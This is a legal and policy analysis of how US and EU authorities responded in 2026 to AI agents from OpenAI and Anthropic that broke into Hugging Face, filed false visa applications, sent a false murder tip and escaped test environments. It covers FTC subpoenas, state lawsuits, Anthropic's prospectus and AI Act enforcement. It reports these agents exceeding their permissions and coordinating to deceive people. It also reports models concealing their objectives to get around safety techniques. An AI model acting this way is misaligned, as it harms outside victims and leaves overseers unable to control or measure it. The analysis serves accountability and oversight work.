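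The visa case may also have been a cybersecurity incident, even though the State Department says that none of its systems were compromised. The federal definition includes violations of law, security policies or acceptable-use policies, and false visa applications could violate any of these.

The co-founder of the security company Mitiga criticises the guidance from the victims' point of view in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. By his count, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 accounts between July and October of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or evaluation. About half involved an outside party, yet the guidance is for the organisations that run the agents. He recommends that possible victims keep their own logs where agents cannot reach them, and treat an agent's account of its own actions as unverified.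 He has an interest in this advice because his company sells security services, but the Australian Medicare case supports it.

The agencies gave some attention to victims, advising developers to create a channel for outsiders to report suspicious activity. Such a channel would have helped only victims who had noticed something, and most of the organisations in the summer's cases had not.

NIST plans to update its main guide to incident response and may add a section on AI systems that malfunction or take unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. NIST also wants to examine what incident reports about AI should contain. These documents will be voluntary too, though a regulator or a court could later treat them as a standard of reasonable care.

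### From October to December

At its meeting on 15 October, the Force assigned Michael to build a reporting system. According to Stan, the system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. That scope is broader than the agencies' definition of a control incident, which excludes actions that an attacker directed. Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross took charge of a working group on the accord, and the Force commissioned the president's science advisers to study AI risks. The 120 days began on 15 October, when the charter was adopted, so the Force's own deadline is 12 February 2027.

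The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* reported that Michael promised on 4 November that the Force would publish "in the next week or two" all the laws and regulations that apply to American AI developers. He wanted to give the public confidence in the companies, and warned that otherwise "535 legislators" might write a regulation that could "kill the industry".

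The list would have been useful because it would have shown which law, if any, was behind the demand of 9 October. Michael's two weeks ended on 18 November, and it is unclear whether the Force ever published the list. Neither CNA's account of the Force's meeting on 12 November nor the Czech news site iDNES.cz's account of its December meeting mentions one.

At the November meeting, the Force turned from warnings to incentives, but accounts differ on who would benefit. Citing a statement from an administration spokesperson, Reuters reported in a story carried by CNA that members had discussed how operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, could report vulnerabilities and cyberattacks "without fear of legal consequences". Michael separately described progress on national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents.

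Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* goes further, stating that the Force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for AI companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. It cites an unnamed administration official. The Reuters version is more reliable, because Emergent sells software for building apps and its article dates the meeting both to Thursday and to 14 November, a Saturday. The administration clearly discussed protection for victims of AI-powered attacks, but there is only weak evidence that it offered the same protection to the companies whose agents carry out the attacks.

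Even by Emergent's account, the Force only gave advice. Each agency would still have to decide whether to follow it, and an agency's promise of leniency would not bind a state attorney general or a private plaintiff. Congress could give broader protection. A 2015 law already gives some protection to businesses that share information about cyber threats, but CNA reported that the law was due to expire in December.

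In early December, representatives of the AI companies met federal officials to discuss the accord. iDNES.cz reported that, according to the White House, the companies promised to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. They want the independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027 and assess whether they have complied.

These were the first dates attached to the accord, and they make it easier to tell whether a company is keeping its commitments. A company without an auditor on 1 January will have missed a public deadline, although the accord provides no penalty for that. The White House set no comparable date for Michael's reporting system. Almost two months after the Force called reporting "not optional", its officials were still working on how to do it.

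### Candour and accountability

A useful incident report explains what failed, when the company noticed, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. A company's lawyers therefore have reason to keep a report short and vague, or to argue that the event did not count as an incident.

Anthropic's experience in October could encourage that caution. No federal law is known to have required the company to report the visa applications, and the State Department seems not to have noticed them. Anthropic disclosed them, and the leaders of a White House task force publicly rebuked it. But the rebuke was partly about delay, and it had little visible effect on the company. A company that stayed silent and was later exposed would probably fare worse.

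Aviation offers a partial solution. American pilots who report an unintentional violation to a NASA programme within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless it involved an accident or a crime. NASA removes the pilot's identity before it shares the lessons. A similar programme could protect frontier developers from penalties but could hardly keep them anonymous. There are only a few of them, and readers of a report about a model that filed visa applications would quickly identify its developer.

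The scope of any protection for incident reports matters more than whether it exists. A narrow rule, like the one the Australian parliamentary committee recommended, would protect only the report itself, so the Philadelphia police could still use their own website's records. A broad rule would also protect the company from liability for the event. Anthropic could then fail to discover a false murder tip for 72 days and owe nothing, as long as it eventually reported it.

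A narrow reporting rule works only if officials have other evidence of incidents. The State Department and the Philadelphia police had copies of what Claude sent them, but a near miss inside a company leaves no record outside it, so officials have to rely on the developer's logs and its willingness to report what they contain.

The outside auditors that the companies promised to hire could compare those logs with the reports the government receives to find out whether a company had failed to report an incident. The accord does not call for this comparison, and the auditors would report any gap they found to the company's board.

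## FTC subpoenas, state lawsuits and stock-market disclosure

In October 2026 the White House demanded incident reports without naming a law that required them. Other authorities had older and firmer powers that did not depend on a statute about AI. American businesses may not deceive consumers or treat them unfairly, and a company that offers shares to the public must tell buyers about the risks. On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, and eight states sued OpenAI. On 26 October Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock-market flotation.

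### Deceptive and unfair practices

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Unfairness and deception have separate tests, and the FTC has to satisfy only one. Suppose a developer advertises an office agent that "never acts outside the permissions you give it", and the agent then breaks into a supplier's website to find a price list.

| Test | What the FTC must show | The office agent |
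|---|---|---|
| Deception | A claim or omission was likely to mislead | "Never" is a claim of fact, and the break-in proved it wrong |
| Deception | Consumers who took it that way were acting reasonably | A buyer could fairly take "never" literally |
| Deception | The claim was material, meaning likely to affect a choice | The FTC normally presumes this when a company makes a claim expressly |
| Unfairness | The practice caused or was likely to cause substantial injury to consumers | Depends on what the agent took or damaged, and whom that hurt |
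| Unfairness | Consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury | The supplier's customers had no say over the agent |
| Unfairness | Benefits to consumers or competition did not outweigh the injury | Depends on what a better safeguard would have cost |

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. It also expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims when they make them. A developer that had seen its agent overstep its limits in tests could not lawfully advertise that the agent never does so, even if no customer had yet been harmed. But if the developer had promised only to "work hard" to keep its agents within limits, one break-in would be weak evidence that it broke the promise, because accidents can happen even when a company is careful.

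The deception test is harder to apply to the incidents of summer 2026 than to the office agent. The incidents happened while the developers were training or testing models. A person who uses ChatGPT to plan meals may not care how OpenAI isolates its test servers, though a business that gives an agent its passwords might care a lot. The FTC would have to find specific public claims that the incidents contradicted.

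A practice can be unfair even if the company made no claim about it, and the victim need not be a customer. In 2010 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's case against Neovi, whose website let people create cheques without properly verifying that they controlled the bank accounts. Many of the account holders had never used the site and could not have protected themselves from it. People whose data is stored on one company's server are in much the same position when another company's AI agent breaks into it.

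Injury would be harder to prove because the law protects consumers, and the known damage from the Hugging Face attack fell mainly on a company. The FTC has sometimes treated small businesses as consumers, and a serious risk of harm can count as injury. But the agency would probably need to show how the attack affected the platform's users.

On the last part of the test, OpenAI could argue that the public benefits when developers find out how well their models can hack. That is true of testing in general, but the FTC could object more narrowly to continuing the tests after security systems had flagged suspicious activity. Pausing at that point would have delayed OpenAI somewhat, with very little loss to consumers.

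### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers. It opened the inquiry in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) adds that this was before an unreleased OpenAI model went rogue. If this means the attack on Hugging Face, something else must have prompted the inquiry, and the FTC has not said what.

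The FTC's demands of 14 October to OpenAI and Anthropic ran to more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that the FTC wanted records of security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. With all of these, investigators can compare what a company told its customers with what its engineers knew at the time.

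Curi's source also said that the FTC planned to question top executives about their products. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, the executives might have to testify "before Congress". That appears to be a mistake, since the FTC takes testimony itself and the Axios report that CBS News relied on does not mention Congress.

The FTC sent demands for testimony to Anthropic executives on 26 October, the day the company published its prospectus. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that a spokesperson said people at other AI companies had also received demands, but did not name the companies. Curi thought the focus on Anthropic appeared to support the company's warning to investors that it would face disproportionate scrutiny. The evidence for that is thin while the other recipients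 are unknown.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson joined the other leaders of the Super Intelligence Force in rebuking Anthropic over its agents' forms five days before the agency sent the company its demand. In September he suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests end up hacking someone, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. A company under investigation might reasonably question his impartiality.

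METR's inclusion is surprising because it evaluates models and does not sell them. The FTC Act mostly exempts genuine non-profit organisations such as METR, so the FTC is unlikely to sue it under Section 5. But the FTC can demand documents from anyone who holds relevant evidence, and METR's investigators had seen some of OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face attack. Their notes could help the FTC check what OpenAI tells it. The demand could also make other developers' lawyers more reluctant to give METR access.

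The October demands for testimony are the latest publicly known step. FTC investigations are normally confidential and often take more than a year, so the lack of news as of early December is little indication of how this one will end.

### What a demand compels, and how to contest it

A civil investigative demand can require documents, written answers and testimony under oath, and someone at the company has to swear that the response is complete. The FTC can therefore make companies answer, which Representative Casar could not do when he asked both companies for their agents' logs. The public learns less than the FTC does, because the agency has to keep most of the material confidential unless it uses it in a case. Congressional committees can request the material.

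The FTC may send a demand to learn whether anyone has broken the law, so receiving one does not mean the agency has found wrongdoing. It can close the inquiry without accusing anyone.

A company that thinks a demand goes too far first negotiates with the FTC's staff, who often agree to narrow it. The company can then petition the commissioners to limit or cancel the demand, normally within 20 days of receiving it. For a demand that arrived on 14 October, the period would have ended on 3 November unless the staff extended it. The commissioners rule on their own agency's demand. President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025.

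If the company still refuses, the FTC cannot punish it directly and has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The court can hold the company in contempt only if it disobeys the court's order. Judges usually enforce a demand if it is relevant to a lawful investigation and not unreasonably burdensome.

Courts occasionally block FTC demands. In August 2025 a federal judge in Washington temporarily blocked one to Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's journalism. Anthropic, which has already won a retaliation case against the Trump administration over the Pentagon's designation, might try the same argument. Its case would be weaker this time, because its models did break into other organisations' systems and OpenAI received a similar demand.

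The more practical limit is the volume of records. OpenAI has so many that it relies on its own models to search them for incidents. FTC staff can demand any of these records, but they have to know which ones to ask for.

### What could follow

If the commissioners conclude that a company has probably broken the law, they can bring a case or negotiate a settlement. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, but it can order the company to change its conduct, typically for 20 years, and seek penalties of a little over $50,000 for each breach of the order. Facebook paid nothing when it settled a privacy case with the FTC in 2012, but in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that settlement.

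An FTC order could matter more to a frontier developer than a fine would. In data-security settlements, the FTC has often required an outside assessor to examine the company every two years and report to the agency. A similar order on agents would legally bind OpenAI and Anthropic to the audits they promised in the White House Accord. Settlements can also cover the technology itself. In 2021 the photo-storage company Everalbum agreed to delete facial-recognition models built with pictures from users it had allegedly misled. Anthropic has told investors that the FTC's investigation could force it to change the design of its models, Curi reports.

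Orders of this kind have to be precise. In 2018 an appeals court threw out an order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to run a reasonable data-security programme, because it didn't specify what the company had to do. An order to "keep agents under control" would probably fail for the same reason. The FTC would need to specify safeguards, and engineers still disagree about which ones work.

### Eight states against OpenAI

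The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. All are Republicans except Arizona's Kris Mayes, a Democrat. Every state has its own law against deceptive business practices, so the attorneys general did not need the FTC's agreement to sue. Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

The state lawsuits mainly concern ChatGPT's effect on children and vulnerable adults. They accuse OpenAI of designing the chatbot to encourage emotional dependence and reinforce delusions while misleading parents about its safety, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. They also allege that ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice and instructions for self-harm and violence. OpenAI has defended its safety measures, which include parental controls and reminders that discourage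 long sessions.

The summer's break-ins play a smaller part. According to Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*, Kansas Attorney General Kris Kobach cited agents that reached the internet without permission, hacked other companies and coordinated to deceive people. These incidents may help Kobach argue that OpenAI's general assurances about safety were false, though they don't show that ChatGPT harmed a teenager in Kansas.

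The states want penalties, damages, changes to ChatGPT and the profits OpenAI allegedly made from young users who came to harm. They also allege a public nuisance, a claim more often made about polluted rivers, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). The states have not yet proved these allegations in court.

Arkansas is asking for $10,000 per violation, as Stan (2026) reports in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*. The total depends on how a judge counts violations. It would reach $1 billion if each of 100,000 misled users counted as a violation, but might not cover the state's legal costs if each misleading advertisement did. Counting by user would make an ordinary consumer law a far greater threat to OpenAI than California's SB 53, which has a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation.

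Arkansas also wants the court to restrict OpenAI's advanced testing and its work on models that can improve themselves until further safeguards are in place. Few authorities asked for as much in 2026. The request is hard to connect to the rest of the case, because a judge who finds that OpenAI misled parents can order it to stop, but would need further reasons to restrict research in California that no consumer in Arkansas has seen.

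### The Justice Department's task force

In a memorandum dated 13 October and announced on 5 November, the Justice Department created a Super Intelligence Task Force to coordinate its work on AI. According to the National Law Review, the task force will organise criminal and civil enforcement, keep different offices' work from conflicting, and recommend priorities. It will also handle dealings with the Super Intelligence Force, absorb an earlier AI task force, and write guidance on prosecutions and on how to judge a company's compliance efforts.

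The memorandum gives prosecutors no new powers. It deals mainly with those who misuse AI, such as foreign governments, international criminals and fraudsters, and with protecting America's lead in the technology. It also covers companies that break the law. But a developer whose agents escape a test is hard to prosecute, because hacking offences generally require intent and the company's staff may not have intended the break-in.

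Federal prosecutors should notify the task force, when it asks, before they open an AI investigation and again before they bring charges or settle. They don't seem to need its approval. The National Law Review predicts that the extra step will slow investigations and give companies' lawyers another place to argue their case. The same officials could also affect the FTC's work, because the FTC normally has to offer a case to the Justice Department before seeking a civil penalty from a company that has broken an order.

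The earlier task force was created in January, as part of Trump's campaign against state regulation, to challenge state AI laws in court. The new group therefore takes over lawsuits against states while coordinating cases against companies. The eight attorneys general have some protection from such a challenge because they sued under general consumer laws, which are much harder to attack as unwanted regulation of AI.

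### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 26 October. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

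In its IPO filing, Anthropic discloses the FTC investigation, its possible liability for what AI agents do, and cases in which models escaped testing (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*). It also warns that its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*).

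The S-1's passages on supervision are the most useful to anyone who wants to oversee Anthropic. The company's models "write a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work or introduce vulnerabilities into future models. Anthropic adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result".

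Flaws that one model passes to the next could be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Development might also move too fast for Anthropic to evaluate new models properly. An authority that demands the company's safety assessments may therefore receive work that Claude did, and Anthropic says its own measurements in this area could become less reliable.

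Lawyers write risk factors defensively because investors find it hard to sue over a danger the company disclosed in advance. A warning that AI could threaten humanity is therefore poor evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks that outcome is. Anthropic's statements about present facts in a registration statement deserve more trust, because a company is liable to investors for a material falsehood there even if the mistake was honest. That standard is stricter than any that applies to its blog.

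### What Anthropic must disclose from now on

Since its shares began trading on 19 November, Anthropic has had to publish regular reports on its finances, legal proceedings and main risks, and to announce certain events within four business days. Most of these duties depend on whether something is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Outside these duties, a listed company may withhold bad news unless its silence makes something it has said misleading.

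That exception can apply when a company describes an actual problem as only a possibility. In 2018 Google found that a flaw in its social network Google+ had exposed users' private data. Its parent company, Alphabet, did not disclose the flaw and told investors that its risks had not materially changed. An appeals court let shareholders sue in 2021, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million. If Claude breaks into another company next year, Anthropic would be unwise to tell investors only that its models "could" do such things.

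The SEC's 2023 rule on cybersecurity incidents defines an incident by the danger to a company's own systems and information. A listed company has four business days to report an incident once it decides that the incident is material. Had Hugging Face been listed, it might have had to report the July attack, but a listed developer whose agents carried out the same attack might not, unless they also endangered the developer's own systems, as OpenAI's reportedly did.

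### Investors and the public

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, expects stock-market listings to improve safety at AI companies. In *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?*, published in The Korea Times, she argues that ordinary people will have a direct financial reason to demand better safety practices because their savings and pensions will depend on these companies. She would like rules for critical AI-safety controls similar to those in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals. That law requires managers to assess their internal financial controls and many companies to have auditors check them.

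Investors have an advantage over legislators, because they can sell their shares without anyone's permission. But they care about harm to strangers only as far as it affects the company's value, so the more valuable a developer becomes, the more harm it can do before the harm is material. If an agent did ten million dollars of damage to a hospital and Anthropic paid for all of it, the company would lose only about 0.0005% of its value at listing. Shareholders would hardly have been interested in the false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, though it mattered to the detectives.

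The remedies differ too. If Anthropic hides a serious incident and its share price falls when the truth comes out, securities law lets shareholders sue for their losses, but it gives the hospital no such claim. A company can also comply with that law by disclosing a danger and then carrying on. Investors bought Anthropic's shares after it told them that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

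Shareholders who want more caution may also struggle to get it. *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* (Jarvis, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that its governance structure could make it difficult for shareholders to replace directors and managers. The same structure would protect cautious managers from shareholders who want them to move faster, who may be the larger group because so much money is at stake.

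### Do these inquiries punish candour?

OpenAI and Anthropic found many of the summer's incidents by searching their own records, and published their findings. The FTC then asked both companies for more documents about the incidents, and Kobach used OpenAI's admissions against it in court. Another developer might conclude that it is safer not to search. This is a serious objection to using the disclosures this way, because most of the victims had not noticed the incidents.

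But if disclosing a break-in protected a developer from liability, it could promise customers that its agents were safe, ignore repeated warnings, announce the resulting break-in and owe nothing. The FTC also has to determine whether the company took reasonable care beforehand. A blog post announcing the break-in is weak evidence of that, and the documents the FTC requested are better.

Concealing an incident is also riskier than the objection implies. In 2016, hackers stole the data of 57 million Uber users and drivers while the FTC was already investigating the company over an earlier breach. Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, arranged to pay the hackers and hid the theft from the FTC. A jury convicted him of obstruction in 2022. If OpenAI or Anthropic executives now find another incident covered by the FTC's demands, they cannot safely conceal it.

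Authorities can reward a company for reporting its own misconduct without excusing the misconduct. The Justice Department often declines to prosecute a company that promptly reports its own crime, cooperates and repairs the damage, though the company still has to give up the profits from the crime. The FTC has made no comparable public promise to AI developers, so they must guess how much credit they will get for reporting early.

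The FTC can also weaken the objection by next questioning developers that have reported few incidents or none, because staying silent would then no longer look like a way to avoid an investigation. By late October it had confirmed sending demands for documents only to OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that had disclosed the summer's break-ins, but it had said that more organisations would receive them later.

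## The European Union's powers over general-purpose models

While the FTC had to investigate the summer's break-ins under a consumer protection law, the European Union has a law written for AI, the AI Act of 2024. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for the most capable models. It can demand documents, examine a model from the inside, make a company withdraw it and impose large fines. As far as is publicly known, by early December it had only demanded documents. It had announced no order or fine against a provider of such models.

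### Which models the rules cover

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many products. Under Article 53, a company that offers one in the EU must keep technical documentation and tell businesses that build on the model what it can and cannot do. The company must also have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data.

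Companies have further duties if their model poses a "systemic risk", which roughly means that its capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. Article 51 presumes this of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, though the company can try to show that its model is an exception. This threshold is a tenth of California's, so the developer of a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations has extra duties in Europe but none under SB 53. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as how many people use it.

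Article 55 gives the providers of these models four duties:

- to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
- to assess and reduce systemic risks, whether they come from the model's development, its sale or its use;
- to keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
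- to protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

The risks include cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. These duties have applied since August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply, but frontier developers gain little from the extra time because they replace their models often.

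### The Code of Practice

Phrases in the Act such as "without undue delay" are imprecise, so independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, which a company can follow to show that it complies. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta signed none of it. Meta has the same legal duties as the others but must find its own way to show that it meets them. Companies that sign get a small advantage because the Commission must consider their commitments under the Code when it sets a fine.

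Signatories to the safety chapter must give the AI Office a framework for managing risks and a report on each model they release. They must also have independent evaluators test each model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find qualified evaluators. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, described outside testing as an obligation under the AI Act itself, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). That overstates the requirement. Article 55 requires testing but does not say that an outsider must do it, so a company that has not signed could argue that its own tests are enough.

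The Code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

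The deadline runs from when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The first deadline is shorter for a cyberattack than for a death, which makes sense because an attack may still be spreading and other possible victims can protect themselves if they hear about it quickly.

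The second row matters most for the events of 2026. The Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches, and California's officials thought the attack on Hugging Face fell below their state's reporting threshold. The Code requires signatories to report a serious cyberattack even if nobody was hurt.

### From a request to a fine

The Commission's powers are listed here from the mildest to the most severe.

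| Power | Article | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents and information | 91 | The Commission must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline |
| Evaluate the model | 92 | The documents were insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk |
| Ask for measures to comply or reduce a risk | 93 | To demand risk reduction, an evaluation must have raised "serious and substantiated concern" |
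| Ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | 93 | The step must be necessary and appropriate |
| Fine the company | 101 | It broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and had a chance to respond |

The Act calls the steps under Article 93 "requests", but the Commission can fine a company that ignores one. It can also fine a company that does not answer a request for information, gives a misleading answer or refuses access to its model.

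Article 92 lets the Commission demand access to a company's model, a power that no other authority in these cases had. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for the model's weights and source code, and for access to the infrastructure that hosts it. It may demand "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". It can also make the company switch off logging, so that the company cannot see what the testers are trying. By contrast, UK AISI gets its access by consent, and METR and Redwood Research had to accept OpenAI's terms when they looked into the Hugging Face attack.

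The same regulation lets the Commission act before it opens formal proceedings. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. This could let it act nearly as fast as the US Commerce Department did with Fable 5. But a company might challenge such an order in court. The Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions of the Act that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine, and a judge might not accept that those arrangements can include stopping a product.

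Article 101 of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any developer with turnover above 500 million euros. OpenAI reportedly had revenue of about $13 billion in 2025, and 3% of that is about $390 million, far above California's maximum for a single violation. The maximum for a fine imposed in 2027 would depend on revenue in 2026, which was much higher.

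Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The company can also see the evidence, with some limits to protect other firms' secrets. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### What the Commission has asked so far

OpenAI told EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, as GovAI notes. On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them of their incidents before the public knew, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. By OpenAI's account, it discovered the attack one day before going public, which would put its report to the EU well within the Code's five-day limit.

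The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU. *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a law-firm account on Mondaq, gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

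The AI Office titled these requests "Simple request for information". For some AI products, a company can ignore a "simple" request without penalty. Article 101 makes no such exception for general-purpose models, so these requests were binding.

The Commission did not name the companies it had written to. Virkkunen said it had not written to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the recipients included Chinese companies.

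In mid-October several news outlets reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The story came from Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to Constantin's summary in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient and had sent them requests for information.

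It is unclear how much of this was new. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen listed the same three subjects as in August: security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The October reports may therefore have revealed who had received the August requests. But Bloomberg's sources say the Commission approached both companies in October about the break-ins themselves.

On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires. But she said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO, she added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

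The Commission later summarised its questions in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It had asked about every instance in which a model breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. Representative Casar asked similar questions in August, but the Commission, unlike him, can fine a company for an incomplete answer.

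Both companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. The replies are not public. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

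### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

If the Commission opens proceedings, the companies can point out in their defence that the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model is on the market, and that the break-ins happened during training and tests. gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024) quotes the Act's introductory text, which excludes models used before their release solely for "research, development and prototyping activities". Lawyers told the press in October that this exclusion puts the summer's tests outside the Commission's powers.

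A Commission official gave a different reading in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official agreed that the rules do not apply during testing, but said that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face.

That reading is hard to find in the text. The exemption depends on whether a company has placed the model on the market, which means supplying it for others to use in the course of business. An agent that breaks into a server has not been supplied to anyone. The effects of the break-in may be a good reason for a rule, but they do not mean the model has been placed on the market.

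The Commission has better arguments. Only one of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face attack was internal, so OpenAI may be unable to claim the exemption for the other. Article 55 also requires providers to assess risks that come from a model's development, and most development happens before release. Bloomberg's sources seem to have this in mind when they say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Virkkunen has likewise said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

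These arguments are weaker for a model that a company never releases. The Act's introductory text also exempts a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes a large share of its developer's code, as Anthropic says its models do, could well be essential to the company's products, but no court has yet ruled on what the exemption covers.

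The companies already had their duties in July, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August, so OpenAI could argue that it cannot be fined for what it did before then. The Commission could avoid that dispute by concentrating on later conduct, such as whether the companies reported everything they found in the autumn.

### Models and incidents outside Europe

The rules apply to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. They do not apply to models that nobody offers in the EU, which included Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. The Commission therefore had no clear right to examine that model, although someone in America could have used it to attack a European hospital.

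Virkkunen told the European Parliament earlier in the year that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. She was answering a question prompted by an earlier version of Mythos. These requirements apply only to models on sale in the EU. The threat of withdrawal has the same limit, because the company would lose its European customers, but the model would remain available everywhere else.

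Virkkunen said that companies' warnings about their own products might be marketing, but that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not release it, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A developer that withheld a model for this reason would also avoid most of the Commission's supervision of it.

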